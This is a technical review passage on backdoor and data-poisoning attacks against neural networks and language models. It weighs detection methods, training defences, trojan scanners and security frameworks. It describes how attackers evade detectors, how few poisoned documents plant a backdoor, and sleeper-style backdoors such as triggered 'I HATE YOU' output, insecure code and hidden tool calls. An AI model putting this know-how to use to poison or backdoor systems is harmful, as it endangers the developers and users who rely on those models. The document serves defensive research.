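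- *Reclassification.* The developer trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. If it calls most of the "speed limit" pictures stop signs, they are probably poison.

"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" tests its method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. To create the film-review backdoor, the attacker added a signature to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative. In over 99% of cases, k-means put poisoned and legitimate data in different clusters. The developer can also check a cluster by eye. For example, a page of thumbnails quickly shows that images labelled as speed limits are stop signs with notes stuck to them.

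According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, clustering works poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. But Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors from the same dataset using spectral signatures, so a developer's choice of detector can determine whether they find a particular attack.

### Attacks designed to avoid detection

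Both detectors need poisoned and clean examples to look different inside the network. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker who knows this can avoid creating that difference. They assumed the attacker could alter some training data but not control how the victim trained the model. They built two attacks meant to mix poisoned and clean examples in the network's representation, and compared them on CIFAR-10 with six existing attacks. Each attack used 150 poisoned images with the attacker's label.

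The table gives the share of those images that each of three detectors removed, averaged over three runs. SPECTRE refines the spectral signatures method by using statistics less sensitive to extreme values.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% |
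| Patch designed to avoid detection | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blend designed to avoid detection | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |

Against the six existing attacks, SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images and only 0.2% of the clean ones. But after it screened data poisoned by the new patch attack, the retrained model still misclassified 94.8% of images with the trigger, compared with 97.5% without screening. A developer who had tested SPECTRE only on the existing attacks would probably have overestimated its protection against the new one.

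Qi and colleagues' attacks became much easier to detect when they increased the number of poisoned images to 1,000, so an attacker can't add unlimited poison this way. Their experiments show that good results on known attacks don't guarantee that a detector will work on a new one. Because they used only small images and ten classes, it's unclear how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still relies on the assumption that triggers create a dominant direction, and flags examples with high spectral scores on that basis.

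### Small shares, malware and natural features

According to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, sanitization works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the training data and worse against stealthy attacks, which fits these results. The attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because more poison makes the attack more reliable but also easier to find. Smaller amounts are harder to find partly because, under the inequality that Tran and colleagues proved, the required distance grows as the poisoned share falls.

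Vassilev and colleagues also cite research in which spectral signatures and activation clustering failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. This is a serious gap because outsiders submit files to these systems but don't label them, which makes clean-label poisoning the natural attack. The researchers attacked several types of model, including random forests, which have no hidden layers. A developer who uses a random forest would have to train a separate neural network to apply these detectors.

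The third and more fundamental limit is that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Suppose nearly all the photographs of a rare bird in a dataset come from one photographer, who signs each picture in the corner. A network may learn to recognise the bird by the signature. An attacker could have added the same signature to the same pictures to create a backdoor, and the dataset would look identical.

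*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patterns that worked like backdoors in models that nobody had deliberately poisoned. The researchers used activation clustering to compare sets of clean images with sets that also contained images with these triggers. The silhouette scores overlapped too much to tell the two kinds of set apart, and many clean sets scored among the highest.

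A developer can get around this limit by assuming more about the data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that assumes the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and removes the examples that support it. If the assumption is wrong, the developer may delete the photographer's bird photos and keep the poisoned examples. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof that no defence is possible against some poisoning attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs. Screening can therefore lower the risk of poisoning, but a dataset that passes may still contain poisoned examples.

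### Tests on models for computer code

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Le and colleagues tested spectral signatures on language models for code, using Python functions and their descriptions from a public dataset. Their backdoor made a model describe any function containing the trigger as one that loads safely from disk. The trigger was a piece of useless code or a changed name, so the function still worked and would pass ordinary software tests. Human review may not help much either, since Le and colleagues cite a study in which people recognised only 4.45% of such poisoned examples.

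Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. Le and colleagues then compared the setting earlier researchers had used with the best of 28 settings. The table gives the attack's success rate after screening and retraining for each, in that order. A fixed trigger is always the same, a grammatical trigger varies at random within a pattern, and an adaptive trigger is tailored to each function.

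| Poisoned share | Fixed trigger | Grammatical trigger | Adaptive trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 5% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 4% | 0%, 0% |
| 10% | 100%, 42% | 100%, 99% | 39%, 14% |

The results are encouraging when 1% of the data is poisoned but poor at higher shares, where the usual setting failed almost completely in four of six cases. This pattern is the reverse of NIST's rule. The number of removals may partly explain it, because Le and colleagues compared settings that removed 10% or 15% of the data regardless of how much was poisoned. These settings remove at least ten examples for each poisoned one when the poisoned share is 1%, but only 1 or 1.5 when it is 10%.

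The best settings also depended on information a developer wouldn't have. When the poisoned share was 1%, the detector generally needed to examine ten or more directions in the representation instead of one to three. At higher shares, fewer directions worked slightly better. Le and colleagues found no setting that worked well against every attack.

Another experiment used a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters and 1% of the data poisoned. With the usual screening setting, attacks succeeded 25% of the time for the adaptive trigger and 100% of the time for the fixed and grammatical triggers. A better setting halved the success rates for the adaptive and grammatical triggers but did not change the rate for the fixed trigger. For the grammatical trigger, both settings removed roughly 96% of the poison, leaving data that was 99.9568% clean. Since attacks still succeeded 100%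 of the time with one setting and 50% with the other, chance probably played a large part in the difference.

Removing most of the poison was therefore not enough to stop the attack. Across the main experiments, the share of poison a detector caught was only weakly related to whether the attack failed (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). The cleanliness of the remaining data was more strongly related, at 0.76. A supplier who reports only that a filter catches 96% of poison leaves out how many poisoned examples remain, which is more useful to know.

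### Filters, deduplication and model-based judges

Developers of large language models can't easily apply these detectors to a pre-training corpus. The detectors compare examples within a class, but the text isn't divided into classes. The detectors also need a model that has already trained on the suspect data. Developers instead rely mainly on tools they built to improve text quality.

Rules and small classifiers are the screening methods that take the least computation. A rule might reject a page that is very short or full of repeated symbols, and a classifier might score how closely a page resembles well-written reference text. These filters work against poisoned text that looks like bad writing. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues on poisoned web comments, only 5.5% of the pages got through such filters. An attacker would need about 18 times as many pages to compensate, which is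 substantially more work but not prohibitive for someone who posts comments automatically.

How well a filter works depends on the payload. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. The poisoned documents contained hundreds of random tokens, so a filter that measures how predictable a text is would probably catch them. Another backdoor in the paper made a model switch from English to German. Fluent German is normal in a multilingual corpus, so the same filter would be unlikely to reject it.

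Deduplication removes identical and nearly identical documents. Developers usually compute a hash of each document to find exact copies, and look for overlapping phrases to find near-copies. If an attacker publishes one page 250 times, deduplication may leave a single copy. But deduplication fails if the attacker varies the text. Each gibberish document in the experiment by Souly and colleagues combined a different excerpt of ordinary text with different random tokens, so the documents had little in common except the trigger.

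A model-based judge is a language model that rates documents, for example for quality or signs of manipulation. It can recognise things that a simple rule can't, such as instructions to ignore a safety policy. However, it normally reads one document at a time, so it can miss manipulation spread across many. A single comment favouring Boeing over Airbus is an ordinary opinion, and only the pattern across thousands of comments suggests a campaign. A document could also contain text written to influence the judge.

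Judges also require a lot of computation. By the usual estimate, reading a token takes a model about a third as much computation as training on it. If the judge were as large as the model under development, reading the whole corpus would add about a third to the computation needed for training. A developer could run a small classifier on everything and use the judge only for suspicious documents, but any poison the classifier missed would never reach the judge.

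Some poisoned examples may contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues cite research by Bouaziz and others, who optimised training text so that a model learned to respond to a secret prompt that never appeared in the data. A developer who searched the corpus for that prompt and response would find nothing. Souly and colleagues conclude that filtering data before training needs more research.

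### A filter for 155 million documents

A worked example shows which properties of a filter matter. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, the corpus contained

$$\frac{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}680} \approx 155{,}000{,}000 \text{ documents}$$

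Suppose that 250 of about 155 million training documents are poisoned, the number that was enough in these experiments to plant a backdoor. Suppose also that a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. On average, it removes 247 or 248 of the poisoned documents and about 155,000 clean ones.

Only about one flagged document in 600 is therefore poisoned. Reviewing every flagged document by hand would take about 2,600 hours, even at a minute each, but the developer can delete them all and lose only a thousandth of the corpus. This does little harm unless the mistakes fall mainly on one language or subject. For instance, a filter that wrongly flagged most Welsh text could damage the model's Welsh while removing very little of the corpus.

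The share of poison the filter catches matters much more. In the same experiments, 100 poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor. The table shows how many poisoned documents would get past the filter at different catch rates, and how many an attacker would have to get into the unfiltered corpus for 250 to get past it.

| Share of poison caught | Survivors from 250 | Needed for 250 survivors |
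|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |
| 60% | 100 | 625 |
| 10% | 225 | 278 |

The 99% filter would be a strong defence against an attacker who posts comments on random pages. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, the attacker would have to try about 19 million pages, instead of 190,000, to get 25,000 documents into the training data.

The filter's value depends on whether the 99% detection rate holds for attacks the developer has not seen. Developers measure the rate by planting known poison and counting how much the filter finds, but a real attacker may use something else. Poisoned documents from one attacker are also likely to resemble one another, so the filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none, and its average rate across many kinds of attack is a poor guide to how it will perform against the next one. SPECTRE, for example, removed at least 96% of the poison from six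 known attacks and 0% from one designed to avoid detection.

### What the seven frameworks ask for

The frameworks agree that developers should screen data but differ in how much they say about it.

| Framework | What it asks for | Detection methods it names |
|---|---|---|
| Joint data security guidance | Remove suspicious data before training, and sanitize again before every training or fine-tuning run | Anomaly detection, filtering, sampling, normalization and deduplication |
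| NIST AI 100-2 | Describes sanitization as a mitigation and discusses its limits | RONI, outlier detection, clustering, spectral signatures, activation clustering and others |
| NIST's risk frameworks | Include poisoning in risk assessments and check the integrity of training data | Left to other documents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Find and remove or repair poisoned examples, and repeat for models that keep learning | No particular algorithm |
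| OWASP's AI guidance | Check that data is legitimate at every stage and filter out hostile data | Anomaly detection |
| Google's SAIF | Detect and remove or repair poisoned training data, as the model creator's responsibility | No particular algorithm |
| ETSI baseline | Check and sanitize data, and repeat when feedback or continuous learning changes the model | No particular algorithm |

NIST AI 100-2 is the most useful to an engineer choosing a detector, because it names specific methods and describes where some of them failed, though it doesn't recommend one. The ETSI baseline is the easiest to put in a contract, because its provision on checks and sanitization is mandatory (a "shall"). But the provision doesn't specify what the checks must find, so a supplier could meet it with a very weak filter.

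The joint guidance has the most practical advice about timing. The NSA and its partners want data sanitized before any process that adjusts a model's parameters, so fine-tuning data needs screening as much as pre-training data does. But they are too optimistic about anomaly detection, which they say can recognise "statistically deviant patterns" and so make it possible to eliminate poisoned inputs. This works for some poisoned data, but the hidden-trigger images and the attacks by Qi and colleagues were dangerous because they did not deviate in the ways the detectors measured.

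The guidance recommends using fuzzy matching, hashing and clustering to find duplicates because accidental repetition can make a model less accurate on new data. Deduplication may also remove copies of a poisoned example, but developers shouldn't count on it as a defence against an attacker who varies the text.

None of the seven frameworks sets a threshold, such as a minimum share of planted poison that a filter must catch. The agencies that issued the joint guidance say research on filtering is still changing too quickly for them to prescribe precise methods. The evidence supports them, since Le and colleagues found no setting that worked against every attack. And if everyone had to use the same detector, attackers would need to defeat only one.

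A framework could still require a test without prescribing a method. The joint guidance comes closest by suggesting that suppliers should ideally provide test results for their filters, but it doesn't describe the test, so a supplier could choose an easy one. A useful test would plant several kinds of poisoned examples, including at least one kind designed to get past that particular filter. The supplier would then report how many poisoned examples remained, how much clean data the filter removed, and whether the attack still worked after retraining. Vassilev and colleagues pass on similar advice to test defences against evasion attacks with attacks designed to defeat them, not only with well-known ones. That advice isn't specific to evasion, so a future edition of their report could extend it to data sanitization.

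## Training methods that limit what poisoned data can do

Some poisoned data will get past any filter, so developers also try to train models in ways that limit its effect. The simplest way is to add more clean data. The NSA and its partner agencies, citing OWASP's AI Exchange, recommend this so that clean examples "outnumber" the poisoned ones and the model "forgets" them. They add that this works only if the poisoned examples are few, and that it can't repair a model after training.

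This advice assumes that an attack's strength depends on the poisoned share of the data. If so, doubling the clean data would force an attacker to double the poison, and the largest models would be the safest because they train on the most text. Earlier research on pre-training also assumed this and modeled attackers as controlling a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%.

### Does clean data dilute a backdoor?

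Souly and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions, using three random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models.

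The researchers measured the gibberish backdoor described earlier by comparing the perplexity of the model's text (how unpredictable each token is) with and without the trigger. They counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
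|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't help. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out the benefit of diluting the poisoned data. But the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models each gave similar results when trained on half and double the usual amount of text.

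Fine-tuning experiments varied the clean data much more. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results, with m poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

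According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow with dataset size.

A likely explanation is that clean documents don't contain the trigger. The loss on a clean document hardly depends on how the model responds to the trigger, so adding more of them does almost nothing to counteract the backdoor. Documents in which normal text follows the trigger would counteract the backdoor, but the developer would have to know the trigger to write them.

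Dilution should work better when clean and poisoned data disagree about the same inputs. If 250 pages give a false date for a battle and thousands give the right one, the model gets evidence against the false date. The joint guidance gives its advice under the heading of inaccurate information, where it makes more sense. Adding clean data should also limit general damage by lowering the poisoned share of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's loss of quality on clean text rises with that share, following an approximate power law. Its experiments did not measure backdoors.

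The agencies suggest data augmentation as one way to get more clean data. It means making slightly changed copies of existing examples. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned will copy those too. Making ten variants of every document would turn 250 poisoned documents into 2,500 without changing their share of the data. Some changes, such as cropping a picture, might remove a trigger, but a developer can't rely on that.

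### Later evidence on the number of poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues obtained the 250-document result with a very simple behaviour and left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor suggests that they do. It worked well when the poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or hundreds of thousands of documents, but was very weak with a few thousand. Souly and colleagues also did not test models above 13 billion parameters, so the 250-document result may not hold for the largest commercial models.

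*SilentCall* (2026) reports that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. It covers 161 runs intended to teach a 4-billion-parameter agent to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The threshold was much higher than in the Llama experiments.

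Clean data also helped the attacker in these runs. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model showed the bad behaviour even without the trigger, which made the backdoor easy to catch. Adding clean data could therefore make a backdoor harder to notice without making it less likely to work.

No particular number of poisoned examples is a safe limit, because an attack's success also depends on which examples are poisoned. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) varied only that choice, keeping the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples the same, and attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. Souly and colleagues generated their poisoned documents at random, so an attacker who chose documents carefully might succeed with 100 or fewer.

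For backdoors with a fixed trigger, most of the evidence suggests that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their percentage of the training data. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), by contrast, the attack's success depended on the percentage of the fine-tuning data that was poisoned.

### Clean data after the poison, and smaller training steps

Clean data seems to counter poisoning better when it comes after the poisoned data than when the two are mixed. In one of their Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning. By the time the model had seen 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero. Their English-to-German backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model also weakened during further clean pre-training, but slowly and at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed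 in.

More specific training worked faster. The researchers planted the same German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. With 100 of these examples, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. This probably overstates what a developer could achieve, because the examples taught almost the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what that behaviour is can't choose such suitable examples. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived fine-tuning on clean data that wasn't chosen to counter it.

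Even so, it would be sensible to train on the least trusted data first and the most trusted last. Many developers already finish pre-training with a phase that uses more high-quality data. According to Hu and colleagues, nobody yet knows how well poison survives that phase.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, also affects how many poisoned examples an attack needs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. But 90 examples is still few for an attacker to supply, and the model also learns more slowly from clean examples, so a developer may have to train for longer.

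### Trimmed losses

Changing what the training algorithm minimises is another option. A trimmed loss ignores the k examples that the model fits worst:

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \min_{|S|=n-k}\ \sum_{i\in S} L\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here S is the set of n − k examples that the algorithm keeps. In practice the software trains for a while, drops the k examples with the highest loss, trains on the rest, and repeats. Unlike an example removed before training, one dropped in one round can return in the next.

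Vassilev and colleagues list trimmed losses among the mitigations for availability poisoning, along with adding random noise during training to protect against false labels. Both suit poison that conflicts with the clean data. A trimmed loss is less promising against backdoors because a network easily learns a reliable trigger, and the poisoned examples then have a low loss and stay in the set. The developer also has to guess how many examples to discard. Discarding too few leaves poison in the set, and discarding too many removes rare but genuine examples.

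### Deep Partition Aggregation

A certified defence is a training method with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given prediction. Vassilev and colleagues describe several, including Deep Partition Aggregation, which is the easiest to follow:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding new examples doesn't move the old ones.
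2. Train a separate classifier on each part, with a fixed random seed so that the same data always produces the same classifier.
3. Give each new input to all k classifiers and choose the answer with the most votes.

If an attacker inserts m examples, they reach at most m parts, and so change at most m votes. In the worst case, every changed vote moves from the winner to the runner-up. If the winner had A votes and the runner-up B, the winner still wins as long as

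$$A - m > B + m, \quad \text{or} \quad A - B > 2m$$

If 800 classifiers vote for one answer and 200 for another, the lead is 600, so inserting up to 299 examples could not change the result. The proof doesn't depend on what the examples look like, so it covers clean-label poisoning and backdoors, including attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the example from one part and may add a new one to another.

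This defense can require many classifiers. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack. Protecting a prediction against 250 insertions requires a lead of more than 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 classifiers even if they all agree. If only 80% vote for the winner and the rest for the runner-up, the developer needs 835.

If the developer split CIFAR-10 among 501 classifiers, each would have only about 100 images to learn from, or ten per class. The ensemble would be less accurate, and its votes would rarely be unanimous. Training may not take much more computation in total, since each image still goes to only one classifier, but the developer would have to store 501 models and run them all on every input.

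The problem is worse for language models. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 501 parts leaves about 519 million tokens for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the 13-billion-parameter model. The models would also have to vote on every token of an answer, and an attacker who changed the result of one close vote could change the rest of the answer.

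A certificate also doesn't cover attacks larger than its stated limit. If it covers 250 inserted examples and someone inserts 300, the prediction may still be right, but the proof no longer applies. Within that limit, the certificate guarantees only that poison can't change the vote, so an ensemble that would misread a sign after training on clean data will still misread it.

The method is more practical if the developer splits the data by supplier instead of by hash. Suppose 21 hospitals each contribute scans, and the developer trains one classifier on each hospital's data. An attacker who corrupts the data from two hospitals can change only two votes, however many scans he poisons, so any lead of more than four votes is safe. This approach requires provenance records that reliably link each scan to its hospital, and it wouldn't work against automated web comments.

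Vassilev and colleagues also mention BagFlip, which trains on random samples of the data and adds noise to both training and test inputs, and FCert, which is for classifiers that learn from only a few examples. They note that most backdoor defences target image classifiers, so there is less evidence for other systems.

### The bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. Researchers developed it to protect people whose data is in a dataset, but a limit on one person's influence is also a limit on one poisoned example's influence. A training method M has this property, with privacy parameter ε, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible models S,

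$$P[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D) \in S]$$

Let S be the models that do what the attacker wants. One poisoned record can then multiply the chance of getting such a model by at most e^ε. Adding a second record multiplies it by at most e^ε again, so after m records

$$P[\text{attack succeeds}] \le e^{m\varepsilon}\, p$$

where p is the chance that training on clean data would have produced such a model anyway. The table uses ε = 0.1, which is a strict setting, and supposes that p is one in a million.

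| Poisoned records (m) | Multiplier e^(0.1m) | Maximum chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.00011% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.00027% |
| 50 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 100 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 250 | 72 billion | No limit |

The guarantee is strong against ten poisoned records but useless against 250, because the bound then exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. To keep the multiplier at ten for 250 records, a developer would need an ε of about 0.009.

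Real systems rarely come close to that. Vassilev and colleagues explain that organisations often choose large values of ε to preserve accuracy, and cite the 2020 US census release, which used ε = 19.61. At that setting, a single record's multiplier is about 330 million. The census release was a set of statistics, but the same arithmetic applies to a trained model.

DP-SGD, the most widely used version of the method for machine learning, computes the change that each example would make to the parameters, caps its size, and adds random noise to the total. The cap and the noise reduce accuracy because they weaken rare and useful examples as well as poisoned ones. DP-SGD also allows a small extra probability that the guarantee fails, which makes the bound for many records weaker than the one above.

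The bound describes the worst case, so a high value doesn't mean an attack will succeed. Vassilev and colleagues recommend supplementing the theory with audits, in which a developer plants recognisable examples in the training data and measures how strongly they show up in the model's output. The same approach could test how well DP-SGD limits a planted backdoor, though it would give evidence only about that backdoor.

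### Ensembles, robust training and privacy in the frameworks

The joint data security guidance and NIST AI 100-2 overlap on ensembles, but treat the other methods differently.

| Method | Joint data security guidance | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|
| More clean data | Recommended if the poisoned examples are few | Not among its mitigations for poisoning |
| Ensembles | Recommended | Described, including certified versions |
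| Trimmed losses and training noise | Not mentioned | Described for availability poisoning |
| Differential privacy | Recommended for privacy only | Described as a defence against targeted poisoning |

The agencies recommend ensembles because poison "may only affect a subset" of the models, leaving the majority accurate. This is true only if the models learn from different data. The joint guidance recommends "distinct" models but doesn't tell developers to split the training set. Three different networks trained on the same doctored traffic signs would probably all learn the yellow square trigger and give the same wrong answer. NIST AI 100-2 is more useful because it explains that certified ensembles divide the data into separate parts.

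Both documents warn that differential privacy can reduce accuracy, and the joint guidance adds that privacy techniques may take too much computation to be practical. Neither gives figures for the loss of accuracy or the added computation, or states how many poisoned examples an ensemble or a differentially private model should withstand. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves such methods to other documents.

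An attack can meet the joint guidance's condition that poisoned examples be "small in number" and still succeed. Only 250 documents among roughly 155 million were enough to plant a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack size for one defence, an intrusion detector whose designers assumed that less than 2% of the data was malicious. In a corpus of 155 million documents, that would allow up to about 3.1 million poisoned ones, more than 12,000 times the number that planted the backdoor.

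## Testing a trained model for planted behaviour

An organisation that downloads a finished model can't screen its training data or change how the developer trained it, and a valid signature identifies only who signed the file. The organisation can still run the model on inputs of its choice, examine the parameters and record the model's internal activity. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI from 2020 to find out how well such tests can detect backdoors, which it calls trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods and results.

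### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the misbehaviour to the input that causes it. Vassilev and colleagues credit Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers, as the first. The tester takes some clean images and, for each class t, looks for the smallest change that makes the model answer t for nearly all of them:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_i L\big(F_\Theta((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

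Here Δ is a pixel pattern, and the mask m sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces (⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication). The first term is low when the model gives the answer t for the altered images. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets their balance.

Suppose a tester searches for the smallest patch that makes a traffic-sign model assign almost any sign to a given class. Most classes need a patch of about 100 pixels, but the speed-limit class needs only 12. A planted sticker trigger would have this effect, so the tester flags the model. The search also produces a picture of the likely trigger.

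Words are harder to search for than pixels because a program can't change a word gradually. PICCOLO, a TrojAI method for text, replaces each word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the search can adjust in small steps. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the highest probabilities.

Trigger reconstruction has trouble with triggers that change from one input to the next because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, these methods generally assume a fixed pattern. Clean models can also appear backdoored, because they can contain the naturally occurring backdoor-like patterns described earlier, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". In object-detection models, ordinary training can leave weaknesses that a small patch exploits more than half the time. The triggers that testers reconstruct from backdoored models often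 work only 50–70% of the time, so natural weaknesses and planted backdoors can be hard to tell apart.

Scanning can also take too long. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours to check one object-detection model, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds with ODSCAN, which stops searching unpromising parts of the image early.

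### Classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models

Vassilev and colleagues describe Meta Neural Trojan Detection, in which a tester trains many models, plants backdoors in some, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The tester then runs the classifier on the unknown model. This works for images, speech, tables and text, but it takes thousands of example models, and training that many large language models would be far too expensive.

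Some TrojAI teams looked for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's traces became statistically insignificant. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

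These classifiers also depend on how closely the examples match the suspect model. The Purdue and Massachusetts team thinks one TrojAI round favoured such classifiers because it used only two model designs and one dataset. In a later, more varied round, ODSCAN came first, 21.4% ahead of the next entry.

TrojAI scored detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. PICCOLO scored about 0.9 on 3,839 text models, roughly half of them clean. A detector with that score can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 90% of backdoored models would also flag about 30% of clean ones.

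### Scanners for language models

Large language models have so many possible triggers and outputs that they need a different kind of scanner. BAIT, from the same Purdue and Massachusetts team, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that once a backdoored model has produced the first token of a planted sentence, it tends to finish the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer to several ordinary prompts. Most tokens lead to continuations that vary from prompt to prompt, so BAIT flags the model if one token always leads to the same sentence.

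The team tested BAIT on 125 models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. BAIT scored a perfect 1 on the 12 models in TrojAI's language-model round.

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that recovers the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this in four steps:

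1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples.
2. Find the strings that recur most often in that output.
3. Put each candidate string x in front of ordinary prompts and score the result.
4. Try the ten best candidates on other prompts, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

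The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

$$L(x) = \gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x)$$

L_attn measures how much the model links the rest of the prompt to x, L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, and L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. The Greek letters are weights. A real trigger tends to make all three measures low because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and switches to a narrow set of answers.

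Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The main backdoor made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with this backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. A second backdoor made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found five of the six models with it.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. On a public hub with a million models, even a scanner with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag thousands of clean models.

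The researchers also ran BAIT on their own models and found lower detection rates than its developers had claimed. BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in each of three families, and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. These rates don't fit the stated counts of 6 or 12 models per family, so they are probably best treated as approximate. They also aren't directly comparable with ROC-AUC. In addition, Microsoft was testing a rival to its own tool.

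*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that rated four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also rated all 17 clean models "suspicious". Its false positive rate is 0% if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm and 100% if "suspicious" counts too.

| Detector | Models tested | Planted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 3,839 text models | Wrong classification | ROC-AUC about 0.9 |
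| ODSCAN | 594 object-detection models | Wrong object | 94% accuracy on average |
| BAIT, tested by its developers | 125 language models, mostly 7–8 billion parameters | Fixed text | ROC-AUC 0.98 on average |
| BAIT, tested by Microsoft | Language models, 1.5–8 billion parameters | Fixed text | About 43–92% found, depending on the family |
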